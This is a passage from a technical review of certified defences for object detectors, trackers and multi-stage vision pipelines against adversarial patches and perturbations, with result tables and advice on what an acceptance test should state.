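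Xiang and Mittal argue that a partial box is enough for a self-driving car, which should stop for a pedestrian even if it detects only part of one. That is reasonable for avoiding collisions, although a car that brakes for a frame-sized box would also brake when nothing is in its way. The standard certificates are of little use to a system that aims at a vehicle or measures the distance to it, because such a system needs the vehicle's position.

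A variant of ObjectSeeker guarantees an IoU above 0.5, but only when the patch is far from the object. A mask can then remove the patch without coming near the object, so the detector should draw almost the same box as on the clean image. With the detector YOLOR, the variant certified 48.3% of objects on VOC and 37.8% on COCO. The COCO figure is more than twice the best certified recall of median smoothing at the same IoU threshold. YOLOR is more accurate than the detectors Chiang and colleagues used, but the type of attack probably explains more of the gap, because median smoothing defends against faint noise over the whole image, which leaves no clean pixels to rely on.

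Neither method limits the number of false boxes, so a patch could still make the detector report a vehicle that isn't there. Xiang and Mittal suggest running a patch-resistant classifier on each detected box and deleting those it labels as background, but they don't prove that this works.

### How many objects can be certified

Xiang and colleagues compared the two methods using YOLOR and a square patch covering 1% of the image. They set the confidence thresholds so that the system found 80% of the objects in clean VOC and KITTI images and 60% of those in COCO. A patch counts as "over" if any of it lies within the object's true box, "far" if it is more than about a tenth of the image's height and width away, and "close" otherwise.

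| Dataset | Defence | AP on clean images | Certified recall: far | Close | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | None | 94.3% | – | – | – |
| | DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| | ObjectSeeker | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | None | 70.3% | – | – | – |
| | DetectorGuard | 69.6% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| | ObjectSeeker | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| KITTI | None | 93.2% | – | – | – |
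| | DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| | ObjectSeeker | 92.9% | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |

ObjectSeeker certifies more objects in every case, even though it must also predict the correct label. Neither method reduces clean accuracy much, unlike median smoothing.

On KITTI, ObjectSeeker's certified recall against far patches is higher than the 80% recall on clean images. This is possible because a clean detection requires an IoU above 0.5, while the certificate requires only some overlap. These certified figures therefore do not measure the share of objects that a detector would still locate properly under attack.

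ObjectSeeker certifies only 59% of VOC objects, even against patches far from the object. For each patch position, the detector has to recognise the object with part of the scene blacked out. To avoid false boxes, ObjectSeeker also ignores boxes with confidence below 0.8 in masked VOC images, which probably excludes many correct ones.

Patches over the object are the hardest case, so a certificate against a patch anywhere in the image is no stronger than one against a patch there. About 47% of COCO objects are smaller than the 1% patch, so an attacker can often cover them completely, and no defence can find an object that isn't visible. The masks can also remove small objects. With lines 21 pixels apart, a distant vehicle 20 pixels wide can fit between two of them. If a patch touches the vehicle's side, every vertical mask that removes the patch may remove the vehicle too.

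Certified recall also depends heavily on T. Averaged over all values of T from 0 to 1, ObjectSeeker's certified recall on VOC is 34.5% for far patches, 25.7% for close patches and 4.4% for patches over the object. The first two are a little under 60% of the figures in the table, as expected if most certified objects pass at every threshold up to the 0.6 limit. The third is only about a quarter of the table's 18.0%, so when the patch is on the object, the certificate usually guarantees a box on just a small part of it.

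### Larger patches and different shapes

When Xiang and colleagues increased the patch from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall fell steadily for patches over the object. It hardly changed for patches close to the object or far from it, because a mask can cover a large patch as easily as a small one.

The patch's shape made little difference. The researchers tried rectangles of equal area, from 16 times as wide as they were high to 16 times as high as they were wide. Certified recall for patches over the object stayed between 16.8% and 21.3%. A certificate for a rectangle also covers any shape that fits inside it, such as a round sticker.

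Xiang and Mittal found a similar pattern for DetectorGuard. With the simulated perfect detector, shrinking the patch from 32 by 32 to 8 by 8 pixels, a 16-fold reduction in area, raised certified recall by only 2.0 percentage points for close patches and 2.8 for patches over the object. Object size mattered more. Certified recall against close patches was about 60% for dogs, which tend to be large in VOC images, compared with 20.7% across all classes.

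### Run time

DetectorGuard is fast enough for many live systems. YOLOv4 alone takes 54 milliseconds per VOC image. The second network adds 49 milliseconds, or almost no time if it runs in parallel on a second graphics card.

ObjectSeeker's default setting needs 121 passes of the detector. A reduced version with 10 lines in each direction needs 41 passes, which Xiang and colleagues timed at 771 milliseconds per image on one GPU and 117 on eight. Halving the width and height of the images to 640 pixels cut the time on eight GPUs to 40 milliseconds, or 25 frames per second. Certified recall fell only from 58.8% to 58.4%, but shrinking the images to 320 pixels reduced it to 41.2%.

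The full version would presumably take about three times as long. DetectorGuard certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker when both are limited to less than about 20 times the computation of the original detector. A small drone is unlikely to carry eight graphics cards, but an analyst examining recorded footage can wait for the results. Both methods need far less computation than median smoothing, and the procedure an operator runs in the field is the same one that was certified.

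### Patches and segmentation maps

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura et al., 2022) introduced Demasked Smoothing, which applies the masking idea to segmentation. The method masks parts of the image, fills the gaps with plausible content from an inpainting model, and segments each completed version. It works with any segmentation model without retraining.

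One form of the method detects attacks. Wherever the patch is placed, at least one mask covers it completely, so at least one version of the image is free of the patch. Suppose all versions of the clean image give a pixel the label "road". If a patch changes that label in the ordinary output, the patch-free version will still give "road", and the disagreement reveals the attack.

The other form recovers the correct label by majority vote. Each version keeps so little of the image that a patch can affect only a minority of the versions. If a patch can affect at most two of five versions, and all five give the label "road" on the clean image, "road" still gets at least three votes under attack.

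On ADE20K, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes, the detection form certified an average of 64% of pixel predictions against a patch covering 1% of the image. The recovery form certified 48% against a patch half that size. Recovery is harder because it requires producing the right label, not just detecting that something is wrong.

Small objects are likely to be certified less often, as with SegCertify. If a mask covers a whole vehicle, the inpainting model will probably fill the gap with road. The segmentation of that version then differs from the others at the vehicle's pixels, so the detection form cannot certify them.

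### Do these certificates assume too much about the attacker?

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticise certified defences for relying on strict assumptions about the size and number of patches. They compared DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker with nine uncertified defences, most of which try to find and remove the patch. The table shows AP for detecting people under one established attack. SAC locates the patch with a segmentation model, and NutNet uses a generative model to find regions that don't look like ordinary images.

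| Defence | YOLOv3: one patch | YOLOv3: two patches | Faster R-CNN: one patch | Faster R-CNN: two patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 29.8% | 43.7% | 41.0% |
| SAC | 61.9% | 58.5% | 67.4% | 65.6% |
| DetectorGuard | 68.5% | 68.3% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.2% | 68.9% | 71.5% | 71.0% |
| NutNet | 87.4% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 83.6% |

The best uncertified defences did much better in this test, and an operator who expects only known attacks might reasonably prefer one. But the test's attack was not tailored to each defence. In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the uncertified defences and found that such attacks could substantially bypass them. SAC was especially easy to defeat. PAD, another defence that removes patches, resisted well, which the researchers attribute to a complex model that makes the attack hard to optimise, so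 a better attack might still succeed. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, longer than ObjectSeeker should need on a single card.

The objection about patch size applies only partly to ObjectSeeker. When deployed, ObjectSeeker does not use the patch's size, shape or position. The tester specifies them only to compute the certificate, and can certify the same system separately for patches covering 1%, 5% and 10% of the image. Xiang and colleagues argue that any certificate needs a limit on patch size, because an attacker with an unlimited patch could replace the whole image.

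The objection about the number of patches is stronger. ObjectSeeker's standard masks remove everything on one side of a line, so they may be unable to remove two patches on opposite sides of a vehicle without also removing the vehicle. To handle two patches, Xiang and colleagues combined their masks in pairs. They started from 40 masks instead of 120, but this still gives up to 820 masked images, which makes the defence much slower. Against two patches that each covered 0.5% of the image, they report a certified recall of 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for close ones and 5.1% for patches over the object.

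Even these figures are not complete certificates. Two patches can occupy so many pairs of positions that Xiang and colleagues checked only one pair in 2,500, using 200 images. An unchecked pair might defeat the defence, so the true certified recall could be lower.

Xiang and Mittal also tested DetectorGuard against two patches, checking one-sixteenth of the position pairs on 50 images. With patches over the object, certified recall was 5.0% for two patches of 16 by 16 pixels and 8.7% for a single patch of 32 by 32, which has twice their combined area. For patches far from the object, the number of patches made no difference. Xiang and Mittal suggest treating several patches close together as one larger patch that encloses them all. This would be valid for a cluster of stickers on one vehicle, but patches at both ends of a long vehicle would need an enclosing patch that covers most of it.

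### Newer work on classifiers

DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker were still the only certified defences in Zheng and colleagues' 2025 comparison, and recent progress seems to have come mainly in classification. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which guarantees a warning whenever a patch makes the classifier mislabel a certified image. HiCert masks different areas of the image in turn and classifies each version. Most earlier methods of this type can certify an image only if all its masked versions get the same label. HiCert can also certify an image when some versions get a wrong label, provided the classifier has low confidence in those labels.

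On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, this reduced the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy from 9.1 percentage points to 0.1. However, the gap does not account for false warnings. Zhou and colleagues note that a system that warned about every image would trivially certify them all. HiCert warns whenever a masked version gets a different label from the full image or a low-confidence label, and they accept that this may leave fewer clean images usable without a warning. A buyer would need to see the rate of false warnings alongside the certified accuracy.

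HiCert could perhaps check the labels of boxes a detector has already found. Zhou and colleagues illustrate their method with a military aircraft that someone might paint to evade automatic inspection. On a crowded airfield, a detector would first have to find the aircraft, and HiCert's guarantee would not cover that step.

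## Does a guarantee for one image carry over to a track?

A guarantee for each image carries over to a track only if the tracker also matches the certified boxes to the right vehicle. No published certificate seems to cover a complete tracker that follows several objects through a video, although researchers have verified properties of a simpler system that follows one vehicle in aerial images. A similar problem arises whenever one vision stage feeds another, because the second stage's proof must cover every input the first could produce under attack.

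### How a tracker uses detections

Most trackers run a detector on each frame and link the boxes into tracks, a design called tracking by detection. For each new frame, the tracker does the following:

1. **Predict.** A Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of each object's position and velocity, predicts where each track's next box will be.
2. **Associate.** The tracker pairs the detector's boxes with the predictions, usually by IoU. It chooses the pairs with the lowest total cost and rejects any pair that overlaps too little.
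3. **Update.** The filter moves each track's position and velocity part of the way towards the matched box.
4. **Create and delete.** The tracker starts a new track when an object has appeared in several frames in a row. It deletes a track after K frames in a row without a match.

When the detector misses a vehicle for a few frames, the filter keeps predicting its position, which prevents the track from breaking up (*UAV-Based Intelligent Traffic Surveillance System*, 2025). In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019), Jia, Lu and colleagues cite a recommendation to create a track after 0.2 seconds of detections and delete it after 2 seconds without any, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. They note that deployed systems often use smaller numbers.

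### Fooling the detector and fooling the tracker

Jia and colleagues were the first to attack the detector and tracker together. An attacker who only hides a vehicle from the detector has to succeed in 60 consecutive frames before the tracker deletes the track. Jia and colleagues conclude that such an attack needs a success rate of over 98% per frame, which no attack at the time came close to. Even that rate may be too low, because if the frames were independent, an attack that worked in 59 out of 60 frames on average would have only a 36% chance of working 60 times in a row.

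The tracker hijacking attack exploits the tracker's motion prediction. A patch on the vehicle makes the detector miss the true box and report a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches this false box to the vehicle's track and estimates that the vehicle is moving sideways. When the attack stops, the detector finds the vehicle again, but the predicted position is now too far away to match it. The tracker can keep the false track for another 60 frames, and it doesn't start a new track for the vehicle until the detector has found it in 6 frames.

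The experiments used YOLOv3 on 20 driving videos. Hijacking needed two or three attacked frames on average, and with three it succeeded nearly every time. An attack that only hid the vehicle succeeded at most 25% of the time. The videos were selected by hand and edited digitally, so the results don't show how often a printed patch would work. *PapMOT* (2025) has since described printable patches that disrupt association in the physical world.

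Later results show that an attack on the detector alone can be enough if it lasts longer. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) attacked four trackers in a driving simulator over 300 consecutive frames. Their attack made the detector report many small false boxes instead of hiding real ones. They measured the damage with HOTA, a score that combines detection accuracy with how consistently the tracker identifies each object. With YOLOv3, HOTA fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. In the worst case, there were almost nine errors for every real object. False boxes were rare in the first few frames, and the tracker was largely unaffected until they accumulated.

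A universal perturbation, which is the same for every frame, did less damage. Most of the false boxes it caused were labelled as birds or chairs, and a system that tracks only vehicles would often discard these.

### The nearest thing to a verified tracker

*Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) is the closest work to a tracking certificate. It tests a system that follows a vehicle in aerial surveillance video. The camera covers about 35 square kilometres in images of 12,000 by 10,000 pixels, and most vehicles are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. It takes 1.25 frames per second, so a car at 50 km/h moves about 11 metres between frames, roughly twice its length. The car's boxes in consecutive frames therefore don't overlap, and the tracker has to rely on motion prediction to link them.

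The tracker takes the detection nearest to the prediction and accepts it if it lies within about two standard deviations, based on the filter's estimate of its uncertainty. If there is no such detection, the uncertainty grows and the tracker searches a larger area in the next frame. It stops when the uncertainty exceeds a preset limit. The larger area helps the tracker find a vehicle again after a few misses, but it lets an attacker who has hidden the vehicle place a false detection farther from the prediction.

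Sun and colleagues altered images so that the detection network missed vehicles, then checked what happened to the track. The tracker could compensate for some of the misses. However, the complete system also had an uncertainty that they could not determine by analysing the networks alone, so testing the detector does not replace testing the tracker.

Several of the same researchers then tried to verify the system formally. In *Practical Verification of Neural Network Enabled State Estimation System for Robotics*, Wei Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) describe their work as the first to verify a neural network that feeds this type of filter. (Wei Huang is not the Huang of *COMMIT*.) A longer version, *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* (2020), models the tracker as a set of states with transitions between them. At each step, the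 filter can take any of several detections as its next observation, and each transition has a numerical payoff. Verification then becomes an optimisation problem over the possible sequences of transitions.

The researchers check a system for robustness, which means that it keeps working as expected despite disturbed input, and resilience, which means that it recovers after going wrong. They proved that checking either property is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. With three candidate detections per frame, for example, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences over 20 frames.

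The verifier found cases in which an attack on the detection networks caused tracking errors. In response, the team added more Kalman filters and a runtime monitor, which improved robustness without making tracking less precise. The case study tracks only one vehicle, so it doesn't show that a tracker can tell two vehicles apart.

### What certified boxes imply for a track

The calculations below are an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a tester certifies a vehicle's box frame by frame in a recorded video, for example by median smoothing. If the tracker deletes a track after 6 consecutive misses, one match in every 6 consecutive frames prevents deletion. With the recommended limit of 60 misses, one match in every 60 consecutive frames is enough.

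Consecutive frames are far from independent. A distant vehicle that is too small to certify in one frame will probably be too small in the next 59 as well. If frames were independent, even a weak detector would rarely go that long without a certified box. With a 16% chance per frame, the best certified recall in *Detection as Regression*, the probability of 60 frames in a row without one would be about 0.003%.

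The tracker must also match the certified box to the right track. The box can lie anywhere within its certified limits, and the track's predicted position can be wrong because earlier boxes may have been displaced too. The weight a standard Kalman filter gives a new box depends on which earlier frames had a match, but not on where the boxes were. For a given pattern of matches, the prediction is therefore a weighted sum of past box positions, and limits on those positions give exact limits on the prediction.

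Suppose a car moves at a steady speed and the certificate allows its box to shift sideways by up to 5 pixels without changing size. After each match, the filter moves its position estimate halfway to the box and changes its velocity estimate, in pixels per frame, by a fifth of the distance. A box 5 pixels too far to the right shifts the position by 2.5 pixels and the velocity by 1 pixel per frame. The next prediction is then 3.5 pixels off, and the error grows by a pixel in each frame without a match.

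An attacker can shift every box in whichever direction does the most harm. Together, these shifts can put the prediction off by up to about 8.5 pixels if every frame has a certified box, or about 19 pixels if only every sixth frame has one and the others have no box. The new box can also be up to 5 pixels off in the opposite direction. The table shows the lowest possible IoU between the prediction and the new box.

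| Width of the vehicle | Certified box in every frame | Certified box in every sixth frame |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 40 pixels | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20 pixels | 0.19 | 0 |

If the tracker rejects pairs with an IoU below 0.3, the proof works for the largest vehicle in both cases. At this threshold, it works for the 40-pixel vehicle only if every frame is certified, and it doesn't work for the smallest vehicle in either case.

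These numbers apply when frames without a certificate contain no box, but an attacker can put a false one there. Suppose the 100-pixel vehicle has a certified box only in every sixth frame. In frame 1, the attacker replaces the true box with one 40 pixels to the side. Its IoU with the prediction is 0.43, so the tracker accepts it. The position estimate is now off by 20 pixels and the velocity by 8 pixels per frame. The attacker then hides the vehicle in frames 2 to 5. By frame 6, the prediction is 60 pixels off, and its IoU with the true position is only 0.25. The certified box appears, but the overlap is too small for the tracker to match it to the track. If the attacker also hides the vehicle in frame 7, the tracker deletes the track after its sixth miss in a row.

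One certified detection in every K frames is therefore not enough, unless the proof also covers every false box that the tracker might accept in the other frames. A designer could instead make the tracker ignore all boxes without a certificate, so that uncertified frames count as misses. The certificates would have to be computed from the received frames, and an attacker could try to make certification fail. Median smoothing guarantees certification at radius ε on the attacked frame only if the clean frame has a certificate at 2ε. *Detection as Regression* uses a radius of 0.36, so the clean frame would need a certificate at 0.72, which is more than the paper's 2,000 noisy copies can certify.

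### Identity swaps and invented tracks

Even if every box is certified and the tracker loses no vehicle, it can still confuse two of them. Suppose two small vehicles are at horizontal positions 100 and 112, with the same limits as before. Within those limits, an attack could move the first vehicle's prediction to 108.5 and its box to 105, and the second vehicle's prediction to 103.5 and its box to 107. A tracker that minimises the total squared distance would swap the vehicles, because the total is 4.5 for the swapped pairs and 24.5 for the correct ones. In this one-dimensional example, a swap is impossible if the vehicles are more than 17 pixels apart, because neither the predictions nor the boxes can change order.

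Attacks on real trackers show that a tracker can get identities wrong while still detecting objects accurately. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) attacks trackers that carry information about each object from frame to frame inside the network. The table shows results for two of these trackers on MOT17, a tracking benchmark. "Noise added" means the defender added Gaussian noise to the attacked images.

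| Tracker | Condition | Detection accuracy | Association accuracy | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | No attack | 49.9 | 70.4 | 58.6 |
| | Attack | 51.4 | 42.2 | 45.9 |
| | Attack, noise added | 47.9 | 47.5 | 47.0 |
| MOTRv2 | No attack | 49.2 | 74.7 | 60.0 |
| | Attack | 31.7 | 50.0 | 39.3 |
| | Attack, noise added | 42.1 | 69.1 | 53.2 |

The attack on MOTR slightly increased detection accuracy but reduced association accuracy by 28 points. A certificate that every vehicle keeps a box would not have ruled this out. Adding noise helped MOTRv2 considerably but MOTR very little, and it gives neither tracker a guarantee because nobody has computed votes or percentiles over many noisy copies.

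Invented tracks require a different kind of proof. If a track starts only after 6 consecutive detections, a tester has to show that at least one of any 6 consecutive frames has no false box that could continue the sequence. Most detection certificates only rule out missed or misplaced objects. Median smoothing can prove that some slots stay empty, but an attack could fill many others.

False boxes can also affect real tracks. The tracker pairs boxes with tracks to get the best total score over the whole frame, so one extra box can change the match for a vehicle whose own box hasn't moved.

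### Smoothing a whole video

A tester could in principle avoid the separate proofs by treating the whole tracker as one function that maps a video clip to a set of tracks. They would add noise to every frame, run the tracker on many noisy copies of the clip, and take the median position of each vehicle in each frame. The certificate would then cover prediction, association and deletion together.

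*Smooth-Reduce* (Joshi, Pham and colleagues, 2022) certifies video classifiers by smoothing. A video classifier gives one label to a whole clip, so *Smooth-Reduce* does not need to match anything between noisy copies. Smoothing a tracker would require matching the tracks in one noisy copy to those in another, just as *Detection as Regression* has to match boxes.

The guarantee would also be much weaker per frame, because an l2 radius would limit the total change to the clip. If an attacker changes all 300 frames of a clip equally, a radius of 0.36 covers a change of only about 0.02 per frame. Certifying each frame separately at the same radius covers a change of up to 0.36 in every frame.

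Noise may be a further obstacle. *Tracking Noisy Targets* (2018) added Gaussian noise to a standard tracking benchmark, and every tracker in the comparison performed worse than on clean video. Those trackers are old, and training on noisy video or adding a denoiser would probably help, as it does for detectors.

### The cost of certifying a video

Error rates add up over frames. If each frame's certificate has a 0.00001 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 300 frames (10 seconds of video) is at most 0.3%. In *Detection as Regression*, this rate applies to each of a box's ten limits, so the bound for one vehicle is 3%. A camera that runs all day takes 2.6 million frames, so even at 0.00001 per frame, about 26 certificates could be wrong. As with single images, a stricter error rate would solve this with little drawback.

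Computation is a much bigger problem. Median smoothing runs the detector 2,000 times per frame, or 60,000 times per second for video at 30 frames per second. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, live certification would need about 600 processors working in parallel. Certifying only every sixth frame would still need about 100. On a single processor, certifying every frame of a 10-second clip would take an hour and 40 minutes, which is acceptable for a test before deployment but not for live use.

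A lower frame rate doesn't necessarily mean less computation. Video from the aerial camera that Sun and colleagues used would require only 2,500 passes per second, but each frame has nearly 300 times as many pixels as a 640 by 640 image.

### When one stage feeds another

Many systems pass part of the image to a second network after detection. In a landing system, for example, the second network locates the runway's four corners, or keypoints, in a crop around the detected box. Kouvaros and colleagues (2023) verified a keypoint network, and Noémie Cohen and colleagues later verified the detector with VerifIoU. For each stage, the table shows the largest perturbation at which the stated share of results was still certified. The perturbation scale is presumably one where 1 is the full range from black to white.

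| Perturbation | Share certified | Runway detector | Keypoint network | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 |
| Brightness | 100% | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| | 90% | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| | 80% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Contrast | 100% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| | 90% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

The whole system's tolerance is the smaller of the detector's and the keypoint network's. For white noise, the keypoint network's tolerance is 20,000 times smaller, so the system's tolerance is 0.00000001, or less than a hundred-thousandth of a grey level, which is far too small to matter in practice.

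Noémie Cohen and colleagues call this combination naive, and it has two gaps. The first is that the two stages may fail certification on different images. If each stage is certified on 90% of images, as few as 80% may have both certificates. If each is certified on 80%, the share with both could be as low as 60%.

The second gap is more serious. The perturbation changes the pixels that the keypoint network receives, but it can also move the detector's box and therefore the crop. VerifIoU's certificate only guarantees an IoU of at least 0.5, which lets each edge of a 100-by-100 box move by almost 15 pixels. If the crop shifts by even one pixel, each position in it takes the value of a neighbouring pixel. At the edge of a runway, that could change a value by 100 grey levels or more, which a proof for small changes to one fixed crop doesn't cover.

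The detector's certified outputs must therefore lie within the keypoint network's certified inputs. The keypoint network's proof has to hold for every combination of a crop within the certified box limits and a perturbation of the pixels. If each edge of the box can move by up to 10 whole pixels in either direction, it has 21 possible positions, so the four edges allow 21⁴ = 194,481 crops.

A designer could reduce this number by rounding the crop's edges to a coarse grid. With grid lines 32 pixels apart, an edge that can move within a 20-pixel range has at most two rounded positions, so the tester would have to verify at most 16 crops. The crop would also need a margin so that it always contains the whole runway. This is only a sketch, but it shows that a small change to the interface between two networks can make verification much easier.

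The same rule applies to a military system that finds a vehicle in a wide image and sends a crop to a classifier. A certified radius measured on perfectly centred vehicles is weak evidence of the classifier's robustness on the crops that the detector would produce under attack. Similarly, results from testing the classifier with random noise around one crop may not hold for the crops that the detector supplies, so it is safer to run both stages together on each noisy image.

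Because such proofs are difficult, some researchers look for errors during operation instead. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), for example, adapts a monitoring method from satellite navigation to vision-based landing. It notes that a Kalman filter assumes measurement errors are Gaussian with a known variance. Errors caused by an attacker don't have to fit that assumption, so the filter's estimate may be badly wrong even when its calculated uncertainty is low.

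### Certifying camera and LiDAR together

*COMMIT* avoids separate proofs for each component by smoothing a complete camera-LiDAR detector as one function. Moving or turning a real vehicle changes both sensor readings at once, so certifying the sensors separately would leave open how the system combines their errors. Zijian Huang and colleagues add noise to both inputs and measure how much each can change between the vehicle positions they sample. If the largest changes are M₁ for the image and M₂ for the LiDAR points, and the noise levels are σ₁ and σ₂, then

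√((M₁/σ₁)² + (M₂/σ₂)²)

takes the place of ε/σ in median smoothing. If the two ratios are 0.8 and 0.6, for example, the result is 1.0, and the median stays between the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles.

Zijian Huang and colleagues compared two camera-LiDAR detectors with a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector. The table shows the share of 62 simulated scenes in which each detector has a certificate when the car ahead can turn by up to the stated angle in either direction.

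| Detector | Sensors | Confidence above 0.8, 30° | IoU above 0.5, 10° | IoU above 0.5, 20° | IoU above 0.5, 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 100% | 69.4% | 53.2% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper concludes that combining sensors improves robustness, but the benefit depends on the design. CLOCs is the only detector with a certified IoU at 30 degrees, yet LiDAR alone does better at 20 degrees. FocalsConv always detects the car with high confidence but never has a certified position.

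The certificates cover every angle or distance in the range, but they apply to each one separately. To represent sudden braking, for instance, Zijian Huang and colleagues check that the system detects the car at any distance from 10 to 15 metres. A tracker would also have to link those detections as the car gets closer, which *COMMIT* does not cover.

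## What must an acceptance test state for a certificate to mean something?

A buyer can judge a certificate only if the supplier states the certified property, the perturbations and where in the processing chain they occur, the exact model, the kind of guarantee, and the images tested. The proofs cover only those images, so performance on new images is still a statistical estimate. No defence or aviation body appears to require such certificates for object detectors, so buyers who want a certificate have to write the requirement themselves.

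### A vague claim and its rewrite

Suppose a supplier claims: "Our vehicle detector is 93% certified robust to adversarial attack." The 93% could refer to images, vehicles or pixels. The attack could be faint noise, a change in brightness or a printed patch, and the proof could cover every attack of that kind or only random samples. A complete version might read:

> We tested version 4.2 of the detector, with the delivered weights and 32-bit arithmetic, on 400 images that the buyer drew at random from its own recordings and had not shown us. Each image is a 128-by-128-pixel crop containing one vehicle. For 372 images (93%), we have a deterministic proof that the highest-scoring box keeps the label "vehicle" and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box if the whole crop becomes brighter or darker by up to 10 grey levels. For 20 images, we found a brightness change that makes the detector fail,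 and the remaining 8 are undecided. With 95% confidence, the proof would succeed on at least 90% of new images drawn the same way. The proof does not cover false detections of vehicles, patches, changes to individual pixels, or the software that selects the crop.

The figure is still 93%, but the buyer can now see that it covers changes in lighting and does not cover attackers who edit pixels.

### The property and the perturbations

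Finding a vehicle, placing its box accurately and not reporting vehicles that are absent are separate properties of a detector, and each needs its own proof. Noémie Cohen and colleagues define their property as requiring that, for every image in the perturbation set, the highest-scoring box has an IoU of at least t with the true box. They do not specify the value of t a landing system should meet, or the distance at which it should meet it.

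The buyer has to settle both, because the answers depend on the use. An operator who only needs a cue to look at part of the screen might accept a t of 0.3. A system that estimates distance from the width of the box needs a much higher value. Even at 0.8, a box of the right height could be 25% too wide, which would make the vehicle seem 20% closer than it is.

The supplier should also say whether a percentage counts objects or images. If 90% of vehicles have a certificate and every image contains five vehicles, as few as half of the images may have certificates for all of them.

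The size of a perturbation depends on where the tester measures it. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that detects intruding drones in camera images of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. For nearby drones, the system cuts each image into three overlapping tiles of 1,080 by 1,080 and shrinks them to 640 by 640 for the detector. Brightening a colour tile by one grey level is a change of 7.3 in l2 norm before shrinking and 4.3 afterwards. A certified radius of 5 would therefore cover this change at the detector's input but not at the camera's output. For distant drones, the system uses eight tiles at full resolution, so the conversion is different.

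Physical attacks happen before either stage. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), a call for proposals from the US military's research agency, distinguishes changes to a digital image from changes to the scene, such as stickers on a street sign. It gives physical attacks prime importance because they bypass defences that protect only data already in the system. A certificate with a small norm limit almost never covers a sticker or any other patch.

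### The model and the kind of guarantee

The certified model must be the one the supplier delivers. A certificate for a smoothed model doesn't cover the base model, and engineering after training can also change a network. Belcaid and colleagues trained their detector in one software framework, described its architecture by hand for another, and generated GPU code from that description. They then switched from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which cut the time per tile from 20 to 15 milliseconds. The conversion rounds every weight, so a proof about the 32-bit network doesn't automatically hold for the 16-bit one.

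With smoothing, the tester can avoid this problem by running the noisy copies through the delivered software. Bound propagation results are harder to transfer to that software because the verifier works on a mathematical description of the network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, cite a benchmark on which 3% of verifiers' verdicts were wrong. It was designed to expose floating-point errors, so the usual rate is probably lower. Le and Cao also note that in the 2025 verification competition, the same problem sometimes produced different results on different hardware. An acceptance report should therefore list the verifier's version, the number format and the processor, and identify the weights by a cryptographic hash.

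The guarantee should contain either "for every perturbation in the set" or "for at least 99% of random perturbations", whichever is true. DARPA excluded general robustness to noise from GARD because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that have negligible probability under a noise model. If the proof relies on sampling, the supplier should also say whether the stated confidence applies to one coordinate limit, one box or the whole test.

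### From tested images to new ones

A certificate holds for one image and its perturbations. The next image from the camera is almost never a small perturbation of a test image, so the test report contains no proof about it. The buyer can only estimate how often a proof would succeed on new images.

If all 40 test images are certified, the 95% lower confidence bound on the certified share is about 92.8%, because a detector with a true share of 92.8% would still be certified on all 40 images about 5% of the time (0.928⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). Stronger claims need many more images, even if every image is certified.

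| Images tested, all certified | 95% lower bound on the certified share |
|---|---|
| 40 | 92.8% |
| 100 | 97.0% |
| 299 | 99.0% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

A single failure in a small test widens the uncertainty a lot. Noémie Cohen and colleagues' best white-noise result for runways, which seems to be 35 certified images out of 36, gives a lower bound of 87.5% on the true certification rate. This uncertainty is separate from the error rate of a smoothing certificate, so a supplier may quote 99.999% confidence for each proof and still know little about whether the next image will be certified.

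The bound also applies only to images drawn the same way as those tested. The runway images were synthetic and showed one airport in clear weather, so the buyer can't learn anything from them about fog. A second experiment, on handwritten digits, used 40 images from the training set, on which a network may be more stable than on new data. Forty consecutive frames of one vehicle would also be a poor sample.

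The certified share also depends on the mix of easy and hard cases in the test set. Suppose a tester can certify every nearby vehicle but only half of the distant ones. If 80% of the test vehicles are nearby, the certified share is 90%. If 80% of the vehicles in the field are distant, it is 60%. Belcaid and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their own data. The drone was in a small area at the centre of the image in 70% of cases, but the system has to find drones anywhere in the frame, so they added images with drones in other positions. A buyer should ask for results by object size, distance and weather, with the number of images in each group.

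Finally, the supplier has to include in the total the objects that the detector misses without any perturbation. If the detector misses 20% of vehicles in clean images and the supplier tests only the rest, a certified share of 90% amounts to 72% of all vehicles.

### Variation between training runs

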